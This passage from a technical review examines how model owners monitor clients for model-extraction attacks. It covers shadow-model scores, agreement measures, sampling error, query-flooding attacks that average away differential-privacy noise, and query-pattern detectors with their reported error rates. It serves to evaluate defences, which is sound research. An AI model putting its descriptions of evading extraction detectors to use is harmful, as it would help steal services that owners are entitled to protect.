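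The extraction status divides the shadow's gain by the target's:

status = 100 × *IG*(*S*, shadow tree) / *IG*(*S*, target tree)

Take a reference set of 100 items in two equal classes, so that *H*(*S*) = 1. The target has two leaves. One receives 48 items of the first class and 2 of the second, and the other receives 2 and 48. Each leaf has an entropy of

−0.96 log₂ 0.96 − 0.04 log₂ 0.04 = 0.242

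so the target's gain is 1 − 0.242 = 0.758 bits. The shadow also has two leaves, but they split 40/10 and 10/40. Each has an entropy of 0.722, which leaves a gain of 0.278 bits. The extraction status is 0.278 / 0.758, or 37%.

Label agreement is much higher. If each leaf answers with its majority class, the target is wrong on 4 items and the shadow on 20. They disagree on 16 items if the shadow makes all 4 of the target's mistakes and on 24 if it makes none of them, so agreement is between 76% and 84%. Both models give each answer 50 times, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.5 and kappa is between 0.52 and 0.68.

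The same calculation for better and worse shadows gives:

| Shadow's leaves | Shadow's accuracy | Information gain | Extraction status | Label agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30/20 and 20/30 | 60% | 0.029 bits | 4% | 56–64% | 0.12–0.28 |
| 40/10 and 10/40 | 80% | 0.278 bits | 37% | 76–84% | 0.52–0.68 |
| 45/5 and 5/45 | 90% | 0.531 bits | 70% | 86–94% | 0.72–0.88 |
| 48/2 and 2/48 | 96% | 0.758 bits | 100% | 92–100% | 0.84–1.00 |

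A threshold is therefore meaningful only for a particular measure. With a threshold of 50%, label agreement would flag a shadow that was little better than chance, whereas extraction status would flag nobody until the shadow was right on about 85% of the items. An owner who read "37% extracted" as "safe for now" would overlook a copy that already gives the target's answer about four times in five. The choice of measure can also change how attacks rank against each other, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found when they tested six ways of extracting a language model in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*

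Extraction status also doesn't measure agreement, because Kesarwani and colleagues compute each leaf's entropy from the true classes of the reference items. In the last row of the table, the shadow separates the classes as well as the target does and gets a status of 100%, although the two models may disagree on eight items. The formula doesn't use the leaves' answers either, so a shadow with all its answers reversed would get the same status, though a shadow trained on the target's answers is unlikely to end up like that.

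Adding leaves to the shadow tree can also inflate the score. Splitting a leaf never lowers the information gain on a given reference set, even if the split is meaningless. In the extreme case, a shadow tree that put each of the 100 items in its own leaf would have a gain of 1 bit and a status of 132%. A monitor that uses this score should have many more reference items than the shadow has leaves, or it will score a large tree as a good copy.

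### The choice of reference set

The reference inputs can come from the client's queries, the owner's data or a random generator.

A client's held-back queries are the easiest test data to get, but, as explained earlier, agreement on them can greatly overstate how well the client has copied the model as a whole. Scores are also hard to compare across clients, because each client is tested on different queries, and clients with narrow, repetitive workloads get the easiest tests.

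Using the owner's data as the reference set tests every client on the same realistic inputs. In their experiments, Kesarwani and colleagues drew this set from the target's training data, which probably makes the extraction status too low. A tree usually separates the items it was trained on better than new ones, so the target's gain is inflated but the shadow's is not. The owner could avoid this by using data kept out of training.

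Uniform inputs require no data, and they can reveal a copy that is accurate everywhere. They work reasonably well for a model with a handful of features, such as age and income, where most combinations are possible. For images and text they are close to useless. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, estimated the chance that a random input falls in the region a model was trained for. It was 0.00001% for a classifier of small photographs and 0.01% for a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. A reference set of 10,000 random images would almost certainly contain nothing like a real photograph. Whether the shadow and the target agreed on few of those images or all of them, their agreement on real photographs could be quite different.

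An attacker may also care about only part of the input space. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) treat this as the two sides measuring closeness differently. In their example, an attacker steals a language model for one task, while the defender measures the copy over all inputs. The defence can then look strong although the theft has succeeded. If a product classifier covers ten equally common categories, and a client's copy agrees with it on every input from one category but on only 20% of inputs from the other nine, overall agreement is 28%, which looks harmless.

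A monitor could deal with this by scoring each category separately and reporting the highest score along with the average. Each category then has only a tenth of the reference items, so its score is noisier, and the highest of ten noisy scores will tend to be too high. The categories must also match what the attacker wants, which the owner can only guess.

Kesarwani and colleagues propose a way to grade the reference set itself. They are concerned about sets that the target classifies badly or that contain only a few of the classes. The owner grows a tree from the reference set *S*, runs the full training set *Tr* through it, and computes

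score(*S*) = *IG*(*Tr*, tree grown from *S*) / *H*(*Tr*)

The result lies between 0 and 1. A reference set with only one class produces a single-leaf tree, which removes no entropy and scores 0. A set whose tree separates the training set perfectly scores 1. The owner has to do this calculation because the monitor has no access to the training data. The owner can then pass on the result as a measure of confidence in the extraction status.

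The grade is a sensible check against a bad sample, but it measures how useful the reference set is for training a model, whereas the monitor uses the set for testing. A set can be good for training a model on the main distinctions between classes and still contain few inputs from the region that a particular client has copied. The formula also requires a task that a decision tree can learn, so the owner of an image model would have to replace both the tree and the information gain measure.

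### Sampling error

A reference set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a slightly different score. For an agreement rate *a* measured on *N* independently chosen items, the standard error is

√(*a*(1 − *a*) / *N*)

With 100 items, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points at 90% agreement and 4.0 points at 80%. With 1,000 items, it falls to 0.9 and 1.3 points. The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so a measured agreement of 80% means a true rate of roughly 72% to 88% with 100 items, and 77% to 83% with 1,000. The 100 items in the worked example would be too few to distinguish 76% agreement from 84%. Tramèr and colleagues used 10,000 uniform inputs and found that this gave stable estimates for their models.

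Kappa is noisier than the agreement rate, *a*. When there are two answers and the target gives each equally often, κ = 2*a* − 1, so any error in *a* is doubled in κ. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of models with a true kappa of 0.5 and found that the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. It was wider when the models were almost always right or almost always wrong.

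Rare answers make this much worse. In the fraud example, kappa depends almost entirely on the ten transactions that the target flags. The second shadow flagged five of them, but on another sample it could easily have flagged three or seven. If it still flagged ten transactions in all, kappa would be 0.29 or 0.70, while agreement would barely change (98.6% or 99.4%). A balanced reference set of the same size has 500 flagged transactions instead of ten, which is another reason to use one.

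*Beyond accuracy* (2020) reports that later work showed the original formula for kappa's margin of error to be wrong, so a monitor should not rely on it. Klein and colleagues recommend the *bootstrap*. The monitor draws *N* items at random from the *N* reference items, allowing repeats, and recomputes kappa. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This takes little computation, because the monitor already has both models' answers and doesn't need to retrain anything.

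### When the task is easy

Two models can also agree because both are right. Goel and colleagues point out that two models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of items even if their mistakes are unrelated. With two possible labels, they also agree whenever both are wrong, which raises the total to 82%. A shadow could reach that level by learning the task from any source of correct answers, so this much agreement isn't evidence that it has learned anything specific to the target.

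Kappa doesn't solve this, because it corrects for how often each model gives each answer, not how often the model is right. If the two labels are equally common, these two models have *p*<sub>e</sub> = 0.5 and κ = 0.64, which looks like substantial copying.

*Error consistency*, the measure in *Beyond accuracy*, does correct for accuracy. It uses the formula for kappa but counts two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *a* and *b*, the agreement expected by chance is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). This is 82% for the two models above, so their error consistency is 0. With more than two labels, the measure also counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues correct this in a variant that compares the models' probabilities for each possible answer.

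For a monitor, these measures have two weaknesses. They depend on the target's mistakes, and a good target makes few. Klein and colleagues show that error consistency is 0 whenever one model is always right and the other is not. The measures also use unrelated mistakes as their baseline, but some inputs are hard for every model, and Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A positive score can therefore come from shared difficulty instead of copying.

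A more direct approach is to train a *baseline model* that has never seen the target's answers. The monitor takes the client's queries, replaces the target's answers with true labels, and trains on them with the same learner and settings as the shadow. If *F*<sub>shadow</sub> and *F*<sub>base</sub> are the two models' fidelities on the reference set, then

excess = (*F*<sub>shadow</sub> − *F*<sub>base</sub>) / (1 − *F*<sub>base</sub>)

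is the share of the remaining gap that the target's answers closed. A shadow with 92% fidelity has an excess of 0.8 if the baseline reaches 60%, but only 0.2 if it reaches 90%. The second result could be mostly noise. If the shadow and the baseline differ on a tenth of 1,000 reference items in whether they match the target, the difference of two points has a standard error of one point.

True labels for a client's queries may be expensive or impossible to get. The owner could instead train the baseline on a public dataset for the same task, but the baseline and the shadow would then differ in their inputs as well as their labels.

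Neither comparison appears to have a published test in a monitor. Work on extraction attacks often leaves out the baseline too. Samuelson compared the results of several other privacy attacks with a baseline but reported only raw fidelity for extraction. The lineage check in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues comes closer because it provides a baseline. It sends the same test questions to copies of a language model and to unrelated models, then measures how well agreement with the original separates the two groups. However, this baseline is for finished models that the defender can query, not for shadows trained on a client's log.

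An experiment by Shafran and colleagues comes closest to testing the true-label comparison. They gave attackers part of a target's own training data, without the labels, and trained copies on the target's probabilities, on only its predicted labels, or on the true labels. All three kinds of copy were about equally accurate on both photographs and text. With 30% of the data, they also learned at about the same speed. The researchers conclude that the target served such attackers mainly as a source of labels.

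The proposed correction could miss an attacker who has plenty of realistic but unlabelled inputs. Such an attacker may get a good copy and save the whole cost of labelling, even though the excess over a true-label baseline is close to zero. One example would be a hospital's competitor with thousands of unlabelled scans, since medical labels are expensive. A baseline trained on public data would suit that case better, because it estimates what the client could have built without the service.

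However, Shafran and colleagues measured accuracy, not fidelity. A copy trained on the target's answers can learn the target's mistakes, which a copy trained on true labels is less likely to share. The excess in fidelity might therefore be clearly positive even when the two copies are equally accurate, but the study's results don't show how large it would be.

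## How closely the score follows real extraction

A risk score is useful if it rises as an attacker's copy improves, and rises early enough for the owner to act. To test this, researchers run an attack themselves, measure how good the copy is after a given number of queries, and compare that with the score a monitor computes from the query log. Two research groups have published such tests, mostly on small models.

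### Four decision trees

Kesarwani and colleagues used four decision trees that Tramèr and colleagues had already trained and put on BigML.

| What the tree predicts | Records | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state, from tax records | 191,283 | 37 | 51 |
| Happiness, from survey answers | 51,020 | 7 | 3 |
| Whether Gmail marks an email as important | 4,709 | 14 | 2 |
| Preferred way of cooking steak | 412 | 12 | 5 |

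One simulated attacker sent random queries and trained a decision tree on the answers. The other used the path-finding attack of Tramèr and colleagues, which works out the rules that lead to each leaf. Kesarwani and colleagues measured how well each attacker's copy agreed with the target on test data.

The random attack is an easy test for the monitor because the attacker and the monitor each grew a tree from the same pairs, so the shadow was in effect the attacker's copy. The test is useful for checking whether information gain rises with agreement, and Kesarwani and colleagues found that information gain tracked the tree's learning well. Comparing a shadow with a copy made in some other way would require a different test.

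The path-finding attack builds its copy as a list of rules rather than a trained tree, so the score can differ from the attacker's progress. Early in the attack, the extraction status (the shadow's information gain as a percentage of the target's) ran ahead of the attacker's copy. The attack works out one leaf at a time and uses its queries only for that. But to find a leaf's edge, it has to send some inputs that land outside the leaf, and the monitor's tree learns from those answers too. This early lead isn't really a mistake, since the attacker could have grown the same tree from the same log, and it gives the owner an earlier warning.

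With more queries, the extraction status came closer to the attacker's agreement. Some of this is expected in any successful attack, because the attacker's agreement and a good shadow's status both approach 100%.

The shadow could also match the target less closely than the attacker's copy did. Its agreement with the target on test data was sometimes low, which Kesarwani and colleagues attributed to the difference between the attack's queries and the training data. A tree-growing algorithm picks the tests that best sort the inputs it is given. Path-finding queries cluster near the target's boundaries, so a region with many boundaries and few real emails can take up most of the shadow's leaves. The shadow then makes mistakes where most real emails lie. The attacker's rules don't have this problem, because a correctly located boundary is correct regardless of how the queries were distributed.

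The second measure, coverage, followed the attacker's agreement more closely under both attacks. It depends on how widely the queries spread within each leaf, so their distribution matters less. Kesarwani and colleagues left it out for one dataset with several categorical features, which have no width to measure.

Coverage may work less well for models with many features. If *n* random queries land evenly in a leaf, the box around them fills on average a share

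((*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1))<sup>*d*</sup>

of the leaf, where *d* is the number of features. Ten queries fill 25% of the leaf with 7 features, 6% with 14, and less than 0.1% with 37. A single query fills nothing, although it reveals the leaf's answer. Many of those features may also be ones that the target ignores in that leaf, and an attacker has no need to cover them.

Kesarwani and colleagues compare the curves by eye and give no overall figure for the error. They conclude only that the two measures provide approximate information about what a client has extracted from a decision tree.

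### An attack that repeats its queries

The second test comes from *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020), which is about services that add random noise to their answers. Such services often use *differential privacy*, a mathematical framework for choosing how much noise will hide a given piece of information.

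Noise spoils the equation-solving attack described earlier, in which *n* + 1 queries are enough to find the *n* weights and the constant of a logistic regression. Yan and colleagues restore the attack by sending each query *r* times and averaging the answers, which takes *r* × (*n* + 1) queries. If the noise in each answer is independent and has standard deviation *σ*, the noise in the average has standard deviation

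*σ* / √*r*

An attacker who repeats 21 queries 100 times each against a model with 20 features sends 2,100 queries and cuts the noise to a tenth. An earlier paper, *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2020), describes the same kind of attack on linear and logistic regressions protected by differential privacy.

Yan and colleagues ran the decision-tree monitor of Kesarwani and colleagues against this attack, alongside a measure of their own. These are the readings for a model called Email Spam:

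| Really extracted | Tree-based score | Yan and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|
| 69.90% | 29.47% | 60.74% |
| 89.94% | 60.04% | 82.38% |

The tree-based score was 40 points too low at the first reading and 30 points too low at the second. An owner who set the limit at 60% would have received no warning from the tree-based monitor until the attacker had extracted about 90% of the model. The other measure would have triggered the warning by the time the attacker had extracted about 70%.

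The tree-based score rose by 31 points while real extraction rose by 20. An owner who knew this in advance could have set the limit at 29% and received the warning at about 70% too. But this limit would work for other attacks only if the same relation held, and it probably doesn't. In the path-finding attack, a tree-based score began above the attacker's progress.

### Why the tree fell behind

One would expect this lag from the lower-bound argument. A shadow can only reflect what its own learning algorithm gets out of the log, and a decision tree gets very little out of this one. In the earlier example of a logistic regression copied with three queries, sending each query 1,000 times would give the attacker three nearly noiseless equations, but it wouldn't help the tree, which would still have only three different inputs to separate.

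A monitor could deal with this attack by copying the attacker's method. It would group identical queries, average their answers and add a linear model to its list of learners. An attacker could respond by changing each repeat slightly, so the monitor would also have to group near-duplicates.

Part of the lag may come from the units. In the earlier example, with two equal classes and a target that is right on 96% of items, an extraction status of 29% corresponds to a shadow that is right on 77% of items and agrees with the target on 73–81%. A status of 60% corresponds to one that is right on 87.5% and agrees on about 84–92%. If the Email Spam readings are extraction statuses based on information gain, they could look far too low even for a shadow nearly as good as the attacker's copy. Yan and colleagues don't state which of the two measures from the 2017 paper they ran, so it is hard to know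 how much of the gap this explains.

The comparison also calls for caution because Yan and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method against an attack they had designed, the models were small, and the shadow model was a single tree. It is good evidence that a monitor with one unsuitable learner can warn much too late, but much weaker evidence against monitors that try several learners, which they did not test.

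### A score without a shadow

The measure that Yan and colleagues propose trains no model. It compares the client's queries and answers with the target's training data using the Pearson correlation coefficient. For two matched lists of numbers, *u* from the training data and *v* from the client's record, this is

*ρ* = Σ (*u*<sub>i</sub> − *ū*)(*v*<sub>i</sub> − *v̄*) / √(Σ (*u*<sub>i</sub> − *ū*)² × Σ (*v*<sub>i</sub> − *v̄*)²)

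where *ū* and *v̄* are the averages of the lists. The coefficient is 1 when the two lists rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 when they have no linear relation.

This avoids having to choose a learner, and computing a correlation takes much less compute than training a new shadow. But it requires the training data, which an outside security company doesn't have, and neither does a cloud host whose customer uploaded a finished model. The owner would have to run the monitor or hand over data that may be more sensitive than the model itself.

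The measure also assumes that a client whose record resembles the training data has learned more, which may not hold for other attacks. The attackers in *Knockoff Nets* copied a bird classifier and other image models using general photographs, most of which had little to do with the target's task. A correlation with the training data could miss such attackers. It could also give a high score to an honest client who sends typical inputs.

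### Noise that rises with the score

Yan and colleagues use their score to control the service's answers as well as to warn the owner. They start from a defence such as *BDPL*, which randomises yes-or-no answers to queries near the target's decision boundary. Most honest queries are far from the boundary and get the true answer. *BDPL* fixes the amount of noise in advance, but Yan and colleagues adjust it as the monitor's score changes, so that a client with a low score gets nearly accurate answers, which become noisier as the score rises.

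The setting they adjust is the *privacy budget*, written *ε*, and a smaller budget means more noise. In the simplest scheme for yes-or-no answers, which is not exactly the one in *BDPL*, the service gives the true answer with probability

*e*<sup>*ε*</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>)

This is 95% when *ε* is 3, 73% when *ε* is 1, and 52% when *ε* is 0.1, where the answer is little better than chance.

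If the standard deviation of the noise doubles, an attacker using the repeated-query attack needs four times as many repeats for the same precision, and if it grows tenfold, a hundred times as many. A client wrongly given a high score gets worse answers instead of losing the account, which is a milder penalty but may be harder for the client to notice and dispute.

The defence depends heavily on a timely score, because noise added later can't spoil answers the attacker has already collected. If the tree-based score had controlled the noise on the Email Spam model, the service would have been adding the amount meant for 29% extraction when the attacker had already reached 70%.

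Two later defences for neural networks also adjust the service to a running estimate for each client. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) makes the client solve a computational puzzle before it receives an answer, and the puzzle takes longer as the estimated privacy loss from its queries grows. The answers stay accurate. *QUEEN* (2024) adds up the sensitivity of a client's queries and perturbs the model's outputs in response. Neither estimate measures a shadow model's agreement with its target, so these results are not evidence about how well a shadow's score follows extraction.

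### Neural networks

There is very little direct evidence on neural networks. The 2018 abstract by Kesarwani and colleagues mentions results for them, and *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also describes the monitor as demonstrated on trees and neural networks. Neither gives a figure for the gap between the score and the attacker's real progress. Yan and colleagues plot a comparison for a neural network but report no readings like those for Email Spam.

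No later group appears to have repeated either test on neural networks. A 2025 survey by Zhao and colleagues groups monitoring methods into those based on query patterns, unusual behaviour and information theory, and lists none that scores clients with a shadow model. The three query detectors tested in the 2026 benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* use only the queries, not the model's answers, and none of them trains a copy.

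The closest recent work, Khilar's *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), trained a small "student" language model on the queries from each simulated attack to measure how much the attacker had gained. The alarm relied on the queries alone. Testing shadow-model comparison would also require a second copy, trained by a defender who doesn't know the attacker's learning method, to measure how far the two copies differ.

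The defender's copy might catch up with the attacker's as the query log grows. In Juuti and colleagues' digit experiments, copies trained with poor settings started far behind well-tuned ones but ended about level, and the gap on Email Spam also narrowed as the attack went on. But all the digit copies were neural networks, like their target, and a defender's copy trained with a less suitable learning algorithm could stay behind for longer.

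## Whether the score tells attackers from ordinary customers

The two studies in the last section ran the monitor on simulated attackers. Neither reports scores for honest clients, so neither gives a false-positive rate. A monitor that gave a high score to everyone who sent enough queries could have done well in both.

In *FDINET*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the monitor of Kesarwani and colleagues on honest clients, who got high scores. The test has several weaknesses, but the result is what one would expect from how the score works.

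### A test on honest clients

Yao and colleagues proposed a rival detector, FDINet, and used the monitor for comparison. They ran six extraction attacks, each with 50,000 queries, against each of four image classifiers, which covered everyday photographs, traffic signs, faces and skin cancer. They gave the shadow the same architecture as the target and trained it a little on each batch of queries as it arrived. Their formula for the score is plain fidelity, measured on test images, although they describe it as information gain.

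Honest clients had high average scores, while two of the attacks, DFME and DaST, had very low ones. Both attacks query the target with artificial images from a *generator*, a network the attacker trains to produce useful queries. Yao and colleagues explain that honest queries revealed a lot about the model and artificial ones little. They warn that the monitor may raise many false alarms.

Yao and colleagues plot only averages and give no false-positive rate for the monitor. The results therefore don't show how much honest clients' scores overlapped with those of the other four attacks, or whether some threshold could have separated them. The honest scores may also be too high. Yao and colleagues use test images both as honest queries and to measure agreement, so they may have graded the shadow on the same images it learned from.

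The low scores for DaST were partly correct. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection of everyday photographs, the attacker's copy had the right label among its top three guesses only 35% of the time, compared with 30% for random guessing. The figure for the DFME copy was 97%, so a low score there looks like a serious miss. However, the attacker may have used far more queries than the monitor saw. Shafran and colleagues gave the same attack 20 million queries, 400 times as many as the monitor received here.

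### An honest client can teach more than a thief

The score doesn't reflect a client's intentions. Honest customers mostly send the inputs the service was built for, which are also the best inputs for training a copy.

Two studies of attackers indicate roughly how large this effect is. In the experiments described earlier, Shafran and colleagues used the target's own training images to represent realistic data. In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) ran four attacks with less realistic queries. Both groups attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers that were about 95% accurate, and in these runs the attacker received full probabilities.

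| Queries | Number | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Images from the target's training set | 5,000 | 79.2% |
| Images from the target's training set | 25,000 | 92.1% |
| Photographs from a collection with other classes (CIFAR-100) | 50,000 | 79.9% |
| General photographs (TinyImageNet) | 50,000 | 78.9% |
| Altered versions of a few real images (JBDA attack) | 50,000 | 41.0% |
| Altered versions of a few real images (JBRAND attack) | 50,000 | 43.3% |

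The comparison is rough, because the two groups trained their models differently. Real customers also don't have the target's training images, although Shafran and colleagues think other images from the same source might work equally well. Still, 5,000 realistic images produced about as good a copy as 50,000 less relevant ones. A shadow model trained on each of these query logs would probably score highest on the realistic one. A photo-sharing site that sent every upload for labelling could therefore look like the most dangerous client on the service.

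The same pattern holds for text. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, a copy trained on a tenth of the target's training inputs was 77.9% accurate, compared with 83.6% for the target. Adding unrelated queries helped mainly when the attacker had few realistic ones. On CIFAR-10, it improved the result by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% for one with half of it.

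Atli and colleagues conclude that a detector cannot tell an attacker from an honest client if the attacker has plenty of unlabelled data like the target's, because both then send the same kind of queries. They consider such an attacker realistic, because public datasets, search engines and data vendors supply large amounts of data for almost any task.

They argue this point without testing it, but their detector's results are consistent with it. The detector classifies each query separately, using a network trained to tell the target's training images from 90,000 general photographs. The attacker then sent other general photographs. For traffic signs and retinas, which look nothing like general photographs, the detector caught 99% of attack queries and passed 99% of honest ones. For birds, both figures were 93%. For a classifier of 256 kinds of everyday object, many of which also appear in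 the general photographs, it caught 63% of attack queries and passed only 56% of honest ones, compared with the 50% for both that random guessing would give.

A shadow-model score has the same problem. If two clients send the same kind of queries, shadows trained on their logs will score about the same, whatever the clients intend. A later section covers proofs that extend this point.

### Exposure without intent

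One reply is that the owner may want to know how much of the model a client could rebuild, whatever the client's intentions. An honest customer keeps the model's answers, and may later start a competing service, be bought by a competitor or have its files stolen. On this view, a high score for a large honest customer is not a false positive, because it correctly measures how much of the model that customer could rebuild.

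The reply is reasonable, but it limits how the owner can respond to a warning. Closing flagged accounts would punish some of the best customers. The owner could instead take measures that harm honest clients less, such as using the contract to forbid training on the model's answers, or returning only labels to clients who don't need probabilities.

A measure of exposure must also be accurate, so the lag described in the last section is as much a problem here as in a detector. For large clients, the score may also add little to a count of queries, because everyone who sends 25,000 typical inputs might score near the maximum for a trained copy.

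One might also doubt that attackers with realistic data are worth worrying about. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, assume that attackers have little or no such data, since someone with enough of it doesn't need to steal a model. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost about $2,000 through Google or $2,400 through Amazon, so an attacker who already has the images wouldn't save much by stealing the model.

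Their figures can also support the opposite conclusion. An attacker with 3,000 realistic images spends less than the $2,400 if each query costs under $0.80, while one who needs 20 million artificial queries spends less only if each costs under $0.00012. At Google's 2016 minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the realistic attack would cost $1.50 and the artificial one $10,000. The realistic attack, which is harder to tell from honest use, would therefore be much cheaper, although its copy would be less accurate and the calculation treats the images as free.

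### Detectors that look only at queries

Query-pattern detectors examine a client's inputs without training a copy of the model. Their reported evaluations include results for honest clients, which offer a rough comparison for a shadow-model score. The five detectors below protect image classifiers, and detectors for language-model traffic come later.

*PRADA*, from the same work as the handwritten-digit experiments described earlier, measures the distance from each new query to the nearest earlier query that received the same label. These distances should roughly follow a bell curve for an honest client, but an attacker who makes new queries by altering old ones in fixed steps produces spikes. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA uses a standard statistic, the Shapiro-Wilk *W*, to measure how well they fit a bell curve, and raises an alarm if *W* falls below a threshold.

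PRADA's designers simulated 30 honest clients with 6,000 queries each. The clients sent images from the target's own dataset, images from a similar dataset (American postal digits or Belgian traffic signs), or random pixels. On digits, PRADA caught all three attacks without a false alarm. One attack took 5,560 queries to catch, and the others took between 120 and 140. On traffic signs, PRADA missed one of four attacks at the lower thresholds. At a higher threshold, it caught all four but raised many false alarms for one kind of honest client, a self-driving car that sends 30 pictures of the same sign as it approaches.

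The false-positive rates for PRADA also need conversion. Its designers split each honest client's queries into 120 chunks of 50 and counted the share of chunks with an alarm. One of the traffic-sign settings had a rate of 0.6%. If those alarms fell independently and evenly across clients, about half of all honest clients would trigger at least one in 6,000 queries:

1 − (1 − 0.006)<sup>120</sup> = 0.51

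If they fell mostly on a few unusual clients, the share would be much lower. The published rate doesn't distinguish these cases.

*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes *VarDetect*, which compares a client's last 100 queries with the training data. It first passes the images through a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each image to a short list of numbers. The designers train this network to place training images in one region and noisy versions of them in another. VarDetect then measures how far the client's queries, as a group, lie from the training images. It doesn't flag single odd queries, because honest users send those too.

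Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on classifiers of clothing, traffic signs and house numbers. Their honest clients sent either test images or images from similar classes absent from the target's training data, such as other traffic signs. At a threshold of 0.25, VarDetect detected all three types of attack but also raised alarms for honest clients who sent clothing or traffic signs from these new classes. At 0.5, it detected all three attacks and raised no alarms for honest clients. The paper reports only whether each type of client set off an alarm, so it gives no percentage to compare with other detectors.

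*HODA*, the detector of Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, uses snapshots of the target saved during its training. It runs each query through 5 or 11 snapshots and records when the predicted label stops changing. The label settles early in training for most ordinary images and late for most attack images. HODA makes a histogram of these settling times for each client and measures its distance from the normal histogram as 1 minus the correlation between the two.

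Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated 10,000 honest clients and 10,000 attackers for each of four attacks. With 11 snapshots and 100 queries per client, HODA caught every attacker and flagged 0.02% of honest clients. These figures are excellent, but the honest clients were close to ideal. The researchers split the target's test set at random, used 40% of it to set the threshold, and drew all the honest clients from the other 60%. They set the threshold at the largest distance in 40,000 simulated sequences from the 40%, so further sequences from the same test set should rarely exceed it. The low rate of false alarms mostly shows that two random parts of one test set resemble each other. They also tried images from a different collection and call HODA's performance there decent.

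*FDINet* measures how far each query lies from typical training images for each label at five layers of the target model. A small classifier uses these distances to classify each query, and *FDINet* averages the results over a batch. With batches of 50 queries, it detected between 80% and 100% of attack batches, with false-positive rates from 0% to 4.1%. With batches of 500, it had no false positives.

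The 50,000 queries in each attack make only 100 batches of 500. If there were about as many batches from honest clients, zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. For three of the four targets, Yao and colleagues also trained the classifier on images from the same collection that two of the simulated attackers used, although the images didn't overlap. This gave the classifier an advantage, because a real defender wouldn't know which collection an attacker would choose.

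*ADD*, the detector of Mei and colleagues, keeps a sliding window of each account's latest queries, in the form of features from the target's last layers. It sorts them by predicted label *c* and compares their average *μ*<sub>a</sub> and covariance *Σ*<sub>a</sub> with those of the training images with that label, *μ*<sub>r</sub> and *Σ*<sub>r</sub>:

*d*<sub>c</sub> = ‖*μ*<sub>r</sub> − *μ*<sub>a</sub>‖² + tr[*Σ*<sub>r</sub> + *Σ*<sub>a</sub> − 2(*Σ*<sub>r</sub>*Σ*<sub>a</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup>]

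Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The account's score is the average of *d*<sub>c</sub> over the labels in the window, weighted by the number of queries with each label. The full defence, D-ADD, answers suspicious accounts with random labels.

Mei and colleagues report the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of attack queries. When honest clients sent test images, the rate was 0% for four of five targets and 11.1% for the fifth, a classifier with 100 classes. For honest clients whose data differed from the target's, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 14.5%.

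| Detector | Honest clients in the test | Detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, digits | Same or similar dataset, random images | All three attacks | 0% of 50-query chunks |
| VarDetect, threshold 0.5 | Test images, similar unseen classes | All three types of attack | None, but no percentage |
| HODA, 11 snapshots | Test images | 100% | 0.02% of clients |
| FDINet, batches of 50 | Test images | 80–100% | 0–4.1% |
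| ADD | Test images | 95% (fixed) | 0–11.1% |
| ADD | Similar images from another source | 95% (fixed) | 1.1–14.5% |

None of these tests used the logs of real customers.

### One detector, three error rates

Three of these groups also tested PRADA on CIFAR-10, and their results show that a published error rate may be very different in another setting. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 0.05% after 500 queries with a threshold of 0.973. Yao and colleagues measured 36%, also with 500 queries and a threshold of 0.97. Mei and colleagues measured 95.5%.

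The last figure comes from an extreme threshold. Mei and colleagues needed it because they required PRADA to catch 95% of queries from an attacker who sends ordinary photographs, which PRADA wasn't designed to do. The gap between the other two figures is harder to explain, because both groups chose thresholds meant to keep false positives low and both found that PRADA caught nearly all attackers who altered real images. Differences in how they simulated honest clients may account for the gap.

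Detection rates also depend heavily on the attack. When Sadeghzadeh and colleagues ran tests on CIFAR-10, PRADA caught more than 94% of attackers who altered real images, but under 5% of those who sent ordinary photographs. After 100 queries, VarDetect caught all the attackers who altered images, but only 0.7% of those who sent CIFAR-100 photographs. After 500 queries, it caught 74–100% of attackers who sent ordinary photographs.

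### Suspicion of the unusual

VarDetect, HODA, FDINet and ADD all treat queries as more suspicious the more they differ from the target's training data. Mei and colleagues state as their fundamental assumption that honest clients' queries are, overall, more like the training data than attackers' queries are, and they consider detection impossible unless this holds. PRADA compares a client's queries with each other instead, but it also relies on honest clients behaving in one typical way.

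The score can raise false alarms for honest clients with unusual data. Mei and colleagues sent American postal digits to a classifier trained on MNIST, a different collection of handwritten digits. An ordinary customer might send such queries, but 8.0% of them set off a false alarm at the threshold that caught 95% of attack queries. The rate rose to 12.5% for customers who used only seven of the ten digits, and to 14.5% for those who used only three. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, honest clients' photographs from another collection gave false-alarm rates between 1.1% and 1.8%.

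A shadow-model score would probably make the opposite mistake. A shadow trained on three digits can't recognise the other seven, so it would score low on a reference set with all ten, and the customer would look harmless. The score would instead wrongly flag a client with a large supply of typical digits, whom ADD would pass. The next table shows the expected result of each method for four kinds of client. These expectations are mostly inference, though they fit the test by Yao and colleagues, in which DFME scored low and honest clients scored high.

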